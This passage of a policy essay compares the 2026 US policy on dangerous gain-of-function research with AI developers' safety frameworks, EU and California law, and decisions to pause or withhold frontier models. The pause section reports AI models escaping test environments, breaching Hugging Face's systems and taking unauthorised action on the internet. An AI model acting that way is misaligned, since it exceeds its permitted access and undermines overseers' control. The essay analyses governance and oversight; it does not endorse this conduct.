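The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The government has dropped the list of agents, and the outcomes, which used to trigger a review, are now grounds for a ban. The policy can now cover almost any microbe that can harm a person, animal or plant, or even spoil food or equipment. The second part of the definition therefore has to exclude much harmless work. Serious consequences include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and a loss of trade in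 an important crop.

The bird flu experiments would very probably meet this definition, since both teams set out to learn whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. Under the new policy, the ban would apply to their applications, before anyone infected a ferret.

The definition covers harm whether it would come from an accident, a thief or a reader of the published results. The United States Government counts an "information hazard", meaning harm that knowledge itself makes possible, among the negative effects. A scientist therefore can't exclude a possible attack from the assessment because the attacker would be acting freely. Reviewers don't apply the misuser view in this system, at least when deciding what the government should pay for.

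### From proposal to laboratory

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a flu virus could evolve to evade a new vaccine. The answer would help vaccine makers prepare, but the experiment might produce a virus that the vaccine doesn't stop.

Before applying for a federal grant, the lead scientist must decide whether the project is dangerous research, "potential" dangerous research or neither, and attest to that decision in writing. A project is "potential" dangerous research if it "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences. If the project might fall into either category, the scientist must analyse its risks and benefits with a committee at the university. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and the government encourages universities to include local residents.

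The funding agency checks the scientist's answer and looks for dangerous projects that applicants have missed. If the agency wants to fund a potential case, the team and the committee must write a full assessment of risks and benefits, along with a plan to reduce the risks. The plan has to change the experiment so that the dangerous result won't occur. The flu team might, for example, propose to test separate pieces of the virus against blood from vaccinated people instead of growing a live virus that evades the vaccine. Better locks and training can support such a plan but can't replace changing the experiment.

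A single independent body for all federal agencies then reviews these documents. Its members are to include experts in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. The body normally has 90 days to recommend whether the agency should fund the work. It can finish within 30 days if the work is needed in a declared emergency or is critical to national security, provided that potential benefits exceed potential risks. It must confirm that the project is not dangerous research, so it cannot approve a dangerous project on the grounds that the laboratory is unusually secure.

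Review continues after approval. The university committee must check at least once a year that the team is following its plan. If the work ever looks like it may meet the definition of dangerous research, the team must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours, even if nobody had flagged the project before. For example, if the flu team's harmless fragments unexpectedly combined into a live virus that evaded the vaccine, the team could not finish the experiment before reporting it.

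Each year, the independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern. A scientist or university that breaks the rules, whether by hiding dangerous research or by failing to recognise it, can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The terms of every grant must also make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, for the purposes of the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly obtained money by making false statements.

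### A pause without a review

Little of this review system seems to be operating yet. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the independent body and 120 days, until November 17, to publish detailed guidance. Another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, which would move that deadline to January 2027. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed NIH's guidance as pending, and the government does not appear to have announced that it has set up the review body.

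Meanwhile, the earlier suspension continues. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects can enter the new process only once the guidance and the review body are both in place. Huxiu reports that 40 projects have been suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

This shows why it matters whether work can start before reviewers approve it. When the reviewers of biological research are late, the scientists wait. If a government planned to review AI training but had not yet appointed reviewers, Tarn could go ahead unless the law required approval first. Requiring approval also has a drawback, since those 40 teams have lost more than a year to a process that may eventually approve many of their projects.

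### A ban that depends on a balance

Someone who thinks decisions should weigh benefits against risks can still support a flat ban. If nearly every experiment of some kind does more harm than good, a ban saves the trouble of reviewing each one, and it prevents a committee that is too impressed by the science from approving a disastrous experiment. The government justifies its ban this way.

However, according to a footnote to the definition of dangerous research, some research will help produce medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, and this potential benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". Reviewers may therefore have to weigh the benefits of research to decide whether it counts as dangerous, even though the government bans dangerous research because its risks outweigh its benefits.

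The footnote can be read as advice about the potential cases, with the ban itself absolute. On that reading, the flu team can't get federal money to grow a virus that evades the vaccine, even if vaccine makers badly need the result. On the other reading, a large enough medical benefit takes a project out of the banned category, so the ban is a balancing test with a strong presumption against risky work. The second reading fits the text better because the weighing appears inside the definition, though the first is closer to how officials describe the policy in public.

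The change from listing pathogens to predicting consequences is also incomplete. Under the 2012 policy, a scientist could easily check whether a microbe was one of the 15 listed. But a list can't include a virus nobody has discovered, or a mild one that an experiment is about to make deadly. The new approach covers both, but it requires predictions on which competent scientists may disagree. The new policy helps somewhat by defining an outcome as having "the potential" to occur only if experts would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood.

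It is harder to tell banned research from potential research. Banned research carries a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, while potential research "could potentially" produce one, and the policy attaches no number to either phrase. If experts put the chance that the flu team creates a dangerous virus at one in 20, that could be a substantial risk, given what such a virus might do, or a mere possibility for the independent body to examine. Nor is there much help in the instructions for approved grants, under which scientists should stop work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research" (DGOF is the government's abbreviation for dangerous gain-of-function research).

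### The dispute over the ban

Supporters of the policy think the earlier rules left too much to judgement. Jay Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes it as the first explicit prohibition on such work. Bhattacharya directs NIH, which funds much of the research the policy restricts. His department, HHS, says the policy replaces weak oversight and a limited list of pathogens, and stresses that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests can continue.

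The 2017 panel could only make recommendations to the agencies that funded the research, and those agencies sent it very few projects. An agency that funds research also has a reason not to look too hard for problems in it. A Stanford scholar quoted in Lab Manager observed that NIH tries both to promote research and to stop dangerous research, and that these aims sometimes conflict. A single body for all agencies should reduce this problem but not remove it, because the funding agencies will set up the body and can still make the final decision.

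A ban also holds science back less if scientists can learn the same things more safely. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch made this argument years before the policy, in an interview with the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Researchers can compare the genes of many flu viruses or experiment on parts of a virus, and he argued that these methods produce more general knowledge than making one dangerous strain. He thought giving up the riskiest experiments would change flu research very little and make everyone considerably safer.

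Yet Lipsitch says in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that agencies could apply the 2026 policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive". These extremes roughly match the two readings of the footnote. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research connected with infectious disease.

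Neither of them objects to oversight itself. When Zimmer and Mueller (2024) asked them about the previous policy, Lipsitch gave it an A minus and praised its clarity, although he wanted more openness about the reviews. Gronvall welcomed it but warned that its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Their criticism of the new policy is therefore hard to dismiss as a defense of their own freedom to do as they like.

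ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, adds that the penalties are high for rules this broad. Suppose a laboratory receives $2 million a year in federal grants. A five-year exclusion would cost it $10 million. If a small side project has a 3% chance of leading to that penalty, the expected loss is $300,000, which may be more than the project's budget. The laboratory can protect itself by flagging the project and waiting for a review, or by studying something else. Many laboratories will probably study something else, including some whose work is harmless.

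The suspended projects suggest that this worry is realistic. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. But researchers often study drug-resistant strains, which brings their work close to the third outcome. Huxiu reports that some of the suspended projects concerned antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. However, these projects stopped under the 2025 order, and if the new review clears them quickly, the critics' case will be weaker.

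The loss of preparedness is harder to measure. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM argues for spending more on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting work that could help prevent disease. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, who asks what gap another oversight committee would fill. One answer to her question is the record of the 2017 panel. Segal's argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse, because a better laboratory can keep a virus from escaping but can't stop someone from misusing a published method.

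The clearest gap is in privately funded research. A university that receives federal life-science grants must check all its biological research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report dangerous projects to its main federal funder each year. A company without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, though the government warns that ignoring the advice may affect its chances of future grants and contracts. Lingenfelter's *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (2026) argues that the important test is whether comparable biological risks receive comparable oversight wherever they arise. This policy fails that test, since it can forbid an experiment to a professor with a federal grant but allow a start-up without federal money to do it.

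### Research done on a computer

The policy treats computational work much more leniently. It prohibits purely computational research only if the work involves an "entity of concern", meaning a foreign country, institution or person on government lists. The exemption explicitly covers developing models and software, and even using them to design new biological agents. If a scientist then proposes to make one of those agents, the ordinary rules apply.

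A federally funded team may therefore train a model to design more contagious viruses, and use it to design them, as long as nobody makes one. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the DNA model's training data, but the ban would not have required them to leave out anything.

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) describes the exemption differently, telling the university's scientists that the policy applies to all life-science research, including work done on computers. Both descriptions can be right, because the policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics. Universities may therefore have to check computational projects even though the ban doesn't cover them. The guidance may settle how thorough those checks must be.

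The exemption makes some sense because a design on a screen can't infect anyone, and many designs would fail in the laboratory. Computational biology is a vast field, and a ban that treated every model of a virus as suspect would halt a lot of useful medicine. Governments can also intervene later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical DNA. According to the Harvard page, scientists with NIH funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy by July 2027.

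That later check is incomplete because it binds only people who take federal money, which an attacker presumably won't do. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called on lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online DNA orders. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, they warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

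The exemption also fits badly with the rest of the policy, under which harmful knowledge can count as a serious consequence when it comes from an experiment but not when it comes from a computer. A working design for a more contagious virus would be at least as useful to an attacker as the bird flu papers were. The government's response so far is a plan for OSTP to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The American government therefore counts expected harm before a laboratory experiment but leaves it to later controls when the work is purely computational.

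### How far a training run resembles an experiment

Because the government exempted computational work, officials have not tried early review on AI. The exemption doesn't show that such review is wrong for AI, and several parts of the system could apply to a training run.

The bird flu case supports reviewing a project before it starts, when the people in charge can still change it easily. How much reviewers can learn at that point depends on the project. A flu proposal names a virus and the change the team hopes to see, and a proposal to train a protein model on human viruses is almost as informative. Tarn's proposal would describe its data and computing power, but nobody could predict from these exactly how good the model would be at biology. Reviewers could decide early which data a general model should use and which tests to run, but they would have to review it again when there were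 results.

The requirement to change the experiment also has a close parallel in AI training. For Tarn, the nearest equivalent is leaving the most dangerous biological material out of the training data. Filtering customers' requests is more like improving laboratory security, which is not enough to make a dangerous project acceptable under the biology policy. A government that applied the same standard to AI would give Tarn less credit for its deployment controls than data protection authorities do.

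Rules for stopping midway need more adaptation for AI training. Fouchier's team could see that ferrets in a neighbouring cage had caught the virus. A developer can't see that a model has learned something dangerous unless someone tests for it, so a duty to report within 24 hours achieves little without a schedule of tests. If Tarn tested every two weeks, it could train for up to two weeks past the danger point without knowing.

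A halt would also be expensive. If a $500 million run takes 100 days, each day costs $5 million, and waiting 90 days for reviewers could waste $450 million if Tarn had no other use for its chips. Reviewers of training runs would have to work much faster than the biologists' independent body. But Tarn can save a half-trained model and resume later without losing progress, which is often impossible with a live experiment. It would have to guard the saved copy, as a laboratory must guard a virus in its freezer.

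Outside reviewers would be at least as useful to Tarn as to a university, because Tarn's managers want to sell the model and so have a stronger financial reason to underestimate misuse than a professor does. The biology system combines an internal committee, which understands the project, with an outside body that has less to gain from it. Tarn could copy this arrangement voluntarily, but it would then choose its own reviewers.

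Lipsitch argued that a ban on one kind of flu experiment leaves most flu research untouched. But a ban on Tarn's general model would also stop its many harmless uses, so the biology policy is a better precedent for forbidding one dangerous ability than for banning a whole model.

A virus that leaks from a laboratory can also spread from person to person and cause a catastrophe, even though nobody meant any harm. But the biological weapon that worries Tarn requires someone to want it, obtain the materials and succeed in making it. Much of the case for banning dangerous experiments rests on the risk of laboratory accidents, and that part gives Tarn no reason to count misuse.

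The government can enforce its policy by withholding grants, but Tarn pays for its training with private investment. The threat of losing government contracts might influence a company that wants to sell to federal agencies. A binding review of any other company would require a law, as the government admits it would for privately funded biological research.

Finally, anyone who steals a virus needs equipment and skill to keep it alive and grow more of it, while a file of weights is easy to copy. The bird flu papers were just as easy to copy, but a reader needed years of training to use them, whereas a capable model can explain the difficult steps and answer questions when something goes wrong. If Tarn plans to publish the weights, its position is closer to that of the bird flu teams as they prepared their papers, so the argument for a review before the work begins is stronger.

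## When AI companies' safety frameworks stop training or release

Tarn doesn't need any agency's approval to start a training run. But it can promise to stop if the model proves too dangerous, and the first frontier safety frameworks included such promises. Companies have rewritten the frameworks several times since 2023. Under the current versions, a company is more likely to delay a dangerous model's release than to forgo training it.

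### From a feared attack to a decision

Most frameworks follow the same basic procedure. Tarn's staff would begin by describing a particular way to misuse the model. For example, someone with a biology degree but no weapons experience wants to make a known pathogen, and gets stuck when an experiment fails. According to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company holds workshops with experts to find such scenarios, and for some kinds of catastrophe it needs help from government officials with the relevant knowledge.

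Tarn must then decide how much help would be too much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches a higher threshold, for new kinds of weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

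Next, Tarn tests the model. It might ask two groups of students to plan a harmless experiment that needs similar skills, and give only one group the model. Suppose 10% of the students without the model succeed and 30% of those with it. Tarn still has to judge whether that counts as "significant" help and whether students who succeed on paper would also succeed in a laboratory. Meta typically tests a version without safeguards, to see how dangerous the model would be if they failed. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff set "alert thresholds" somewhat below the dangerous level, so they get a warning before a model reaches it.

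If the model is dangerous enough, Tarn adds safeguards. Google divides these into security measures, which protect the weights from theft and tampering, and deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts and verifying users. Staff then estimate the risk that remains. For its most serious thresholds, Google also requires a "safety case", an argument showing how the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, set out so that outsiders could assess it. Finally, someone decides whether to go ahead.

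Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains the thinking behind this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards the developer adds and how well it tests them. Expected misuse is therefore a reason to build better safeguards first, and a reason to stop only if they are not good enough. This is close to the controls view, but allows for the possibility that controls fall short.

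Companies using this procedure have trouble counting misuse before training, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Google makes its full assessment before a new model's first external release, with lighter checks after rounds of post-training. Meta does more in advance by writing down the abilities it expects, the planned form of release, the likely benefits and the computing power required, and comparing these with existing models. Tarn could use such a forecast to decide against a training run, but the forecast would probably miss any ability that no earlier model had.

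### Which conditions apply to training

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most direct rule. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. The framework concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

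At the lower "High" level, OpenAI can continue training if it protects the weights. It had promised to stop at the "Critical" level but had not settled what would allow it to start again. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the 2025 text, notes that the company had not yet specified its response to that level.

Meta's condition also covers development. If a model would substantially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta lists, the company says it would "deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". This condition could delay work on Tarn's biology model before any customer saw it. But staff can't fully validate a refusal filter without a model to test it on, so some development probably has to continue while they build the safeguards.

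Google treats development more leniently. For a model that has reached a dangerous misuse threshold, adequate deployment measures are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". The security condition has no such exemption, so poorly protected weights could count against further training. Google recommends security meant to resist insiders and well-resourced criminals, but it can accept a different level that it considers adequate. It doesn't expressly promise to halt a training run.

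This distinction makes sense for a hosted model, since a developer can leave request filters until release but needs security before then. It is harder to justify if Tarn plans to publish the weights, because few safeguards will work after that.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. This commitment made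 the training view a company rule for the gravest kinds of misuse.

Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now distinguishes what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known kinds of biological weapon, it will maintain at least its existing protections, which include classifiers that detect dangerous requests, security controls, and exemptions for trusted users. For new kinds of weapon, it will extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

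Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are stricter than its own commitments. It thinks that a model able to help create new biological weapons would probably call for "security level 4" on a scale developed by RAND. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this level would protect the weights from theft by attackers with the resources of a state. Anthropic recommends this security but does not promise it, so it could train and release such a model without breaking its policy, even if it believed the model needed better protection.

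In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only in certain competitive situations and only for "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. A model could be excellent at designing pathogens without meeting that definition. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its managers.

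Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, describe another reason, which concerns honesty. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could force it to adopt very costly protections or even pause.

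The incentive could be large. Suppose a positive test result would delay Tarn by three months and cost it $150 million, while a negative result would cost nothing. If the evidence is ambiguous, everyone at Tarn has a reason to favour the negative reading. Without an automatic pause, the testers can report the danger more candidly, but Tarn no longer has to act on their report.

Critics objected most to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he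 couldn't steer toward the Sirens when he heard them sing.

In Anthropic's defence, a footnote to the old promise would have let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, so anyone who read it knew the promise was conditional. But Williams and Freund think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

They were unhappy with the new version at first but later came to prefer it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They think the last option was the most honest, and they had never thought a real pause was likely. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the new public reports that came with it.

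Their preference is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause, because a false promise is worse than none for a government deciding whether it needs a law. But even an imperfect promise is useful. A company has much more to lose by giving up a model after training than before, and a public promise makes it more embarrassing to give in to the pressure to keep the model.

### Internal use and release

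The frameworks contain few safeguards against misuse by a company's own staff. Google considers background checks and restricted access enough protection against misuse by employees. It requires further measures for some internal uses, such as automating AI research, but mainly because the model might undermine human control or speed up AI development too much.

This leniency makes sense for most misuse. Suppose one person in ten million would use Tarn's model to attempt a biological attack. Tarn should expect two such people among 20 million customers, but only 0.0002 among its 2,000 employees, and it knows who all its employees are. However, employees may have access to a less restricted version, and a spy may take a job to get it. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing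 them.

Expected misuse counts most when companies decide whether to release a model. Google allows an external deployment only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable, although that body can approve small releases to trusted testers without the full assessment. Meta's staff assess the remaining risk before deployment and can demand more tests or safeguards. If Meta later publishes the weights of a model it used to host, it must update its public report on the model's risks.

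The table compares how the four frameworks treat a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

| Company | Training | Internal use | Release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promises to delay only "highly capable" models, in some situations | No automatic stop for misuse | Maintains at least its existing biological safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
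| OpenAI | Halts at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Needs safeguards at Critical | Needs misuse safeguards at High | Management, with advice from an internal group |
| Google | Needs adequate security for the weights | Needs adequate security; relies on staff checks | Needs acceptable remaining risk | Internal governance body |
| Meta | Needs validated safeguards | Assesses catastrophic risk regularly | Needs validated safeguards | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |

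### Who judges the risk, and against what

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether the models they want to sell are safe enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

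Anthropic explicitly weighs benefits against risks. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the risks it has found "are justified by corresponding benefits". This resembles the balancing test in data protection law, except that Anthropic considers everyone at risk, not just the people whose data it used. Anthropic makes this judgment itself. Google mentions balancing safety with innovation, and it can accept weaker security if it decides that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. OpenAI's stated standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a more useful model is not automatically allowed a higher risk of misuse.

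Whether a company approves a model can depend on which standard it uses. Suppose Tarn expects its model to cause ten deaths a year through biological attacks and to save 50 lives a year through faster medical research. Tarn can approve the model if it only has to compare benefits with risks, but if the standard sets a fixed limit, it can't approve the model until it reduces the expected deaths below five a year. A fixed limit protects potential victims from optimistic claims about benefits, but it may also block a model that would prevent more deaths than it caused.

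Outsiders have limited power to check these judgements. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when the trust requests one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a public reader could not assess the risk. It must also show the complete report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Google and Meta consult outside experts where they consider it appropriate. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

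Anthropic has since gone beyond its written policy. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with access similar to employees'. They should be able to spot a careless assessment much sooner than someone who reads a finished report. But Anthropic still makes the final decision, whereas an American funding agency can refuse to pay for a biologist's experiment.

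### What European and Californian law adds

Williams and Freund note that the companies' frameworks became a basis for laws, including the EU's rules for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. These laws make some of the companies' promises legally binding.

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce risks from developing the model as well as from selling or using it. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, so officials may hear about Tarn's training run before it starts.

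The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. The safety and security chapter covers risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Signatories must define in advance which risks they will accept, leave a margin for error, and check each model against those limits.

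Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or keeping the model off the market, and then reassess it. This duty is broader than Google's rules because it explicitly covers development. If Tarn signed the code and found that its half-trained model posed an unacceptable risk of misuse, it would have to address the risk before training further, rather than wait until release.

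But Tarn would set its own standard of acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. It could also take Google's position and argue that further training is acceptable because nobody outside the company can use the model yet. That argument would be weak if Tarn's security were poor or if it had already decided to publish the weights.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to reduce serious risks, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are strongest at release, and the rules don't apply to a company that never offers its models in Europe.

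California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example if a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon.

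SB 53 requires companies to publish certain safety information before a release, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't forbid anyone to train or release a dangerous model. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have prohibited developers from releasing a large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition didn't cover training, but before training began, developers would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down.

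The main new penalty under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, applies when a company breaks its own safety framework. Tarn would break the law by training past a biological threshold only if its framework promised to stop there. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Tarn can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A single $1 million penalty is also small compared with the $600 million Tarn expects to earn from the finished model.

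A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic has a separate framework for meeting its statutory duties, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy is not meant to cover every legal obligation. A breach of that policy may therefore not be a breach of Californian law.

### Models that companies or officials held back

AI companies have restricted releases because they expected misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not offer it to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

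Anthropic thus counted misuse against a general release, but not against training the model or letting chosen outsiders use it. The release view allows this middle course. Its drawback is that honest programmers outside the chosen group could not use the model to protect their own software. An attacker who bribed or hacked one of the chosen organisations might still have reached the model, although that is much harder than opening an account.

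The decision also shows that a framework may explain little about a company's choices. Williams and Freund point out that version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted only weeks earlier, had removed its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category. Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos over a kind of misuse for which its main framework had no threshold. Outsiders can't tell from the framework when the company will do more than it requires.

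In November 2026 Amodei disclosed another delay caused directly by the risk of misuse. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for models that capable. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. The release delay is a clear example of the usual procedure, in which a company tests its safeguards, finds them inadequate, and postpones release.

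The American government had also shown that it could hold a model back. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026, describes a June executive order that called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

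On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the Lawfare analysis, the United States now has a licensing system in practice. That seems right, since a company that has seen officials remove a competitor's products will not feel entirely free to refuse a "voluntary" review.

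Officials could withdraw Anthropic's models because the company hosted them. A government that relies on controlling releases has to act before an open-weight model is published.

These interventions came after training, but the prospect of another can affect whether a company trains a model. On the earlier figures, a 10% chance that officials will permanently block the release would cut Tarn's expected earnings by $60 million, reducing its expected profit from $100 million to $40 million. If the chance exceeds about 17%, Tarn should expect to lose money and has a financial reason not to train the model. An unpredictable licensing system could also deter companies from training a harmless model, so they need to know what officials will object to.

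### Pauses in training

No AI developer is publicly known to have abandoned a training run because it expected people to misuse the model. Several companies have paused or delayed training, though, in two cases partly because of concerns related to misuse.

One case involved Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI was pausing work and slowing the model down as a result.

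On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company described stronger safeguards for its release.

A criminal could do great damage with such a model, so possible misuse was probably one reason for the pause. But a model with these skills can also break into systems without being asked, and the Critical threshold covers both dangers. OpenAI had trained Astra far enough to test it and later prepared to release it. The framework led the company to pause and improve its safeguards, as intended, but not to abandon the model.

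Events at OpenAI that August make its motives harder to separate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the company's new safety measures to Astra's abilities and to another unreleased model, which had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) attributes the pause to the model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical.

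Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic soon paused some reinforcement learning too, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. The companies were reacting to what their own models had done, not to misuse by outsiders. These pauses show that a developer can interrupt expensive training when it is alarmed enough, but they are not evidence that expected misuse would alarm it as much.

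The other case is a delay that Anthropic announced on November 30. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. CyberScoop describes this as a delay to a release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, agrees with Lotz that it was a delay to training. Anthropic said no security incident had prompted the delay.

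Companies keep weights secure largely to prevent misuse by thieves. Anthropic therefore seems to have let one form of expected misuse count before training, even though its policy didn't require a delay. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of theft led to an expected 200 deaths from a biological attack. If six weeks of security work halved the chance of theft, it would prevent 100 expected deaths, and people would still get the finished model, but later. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

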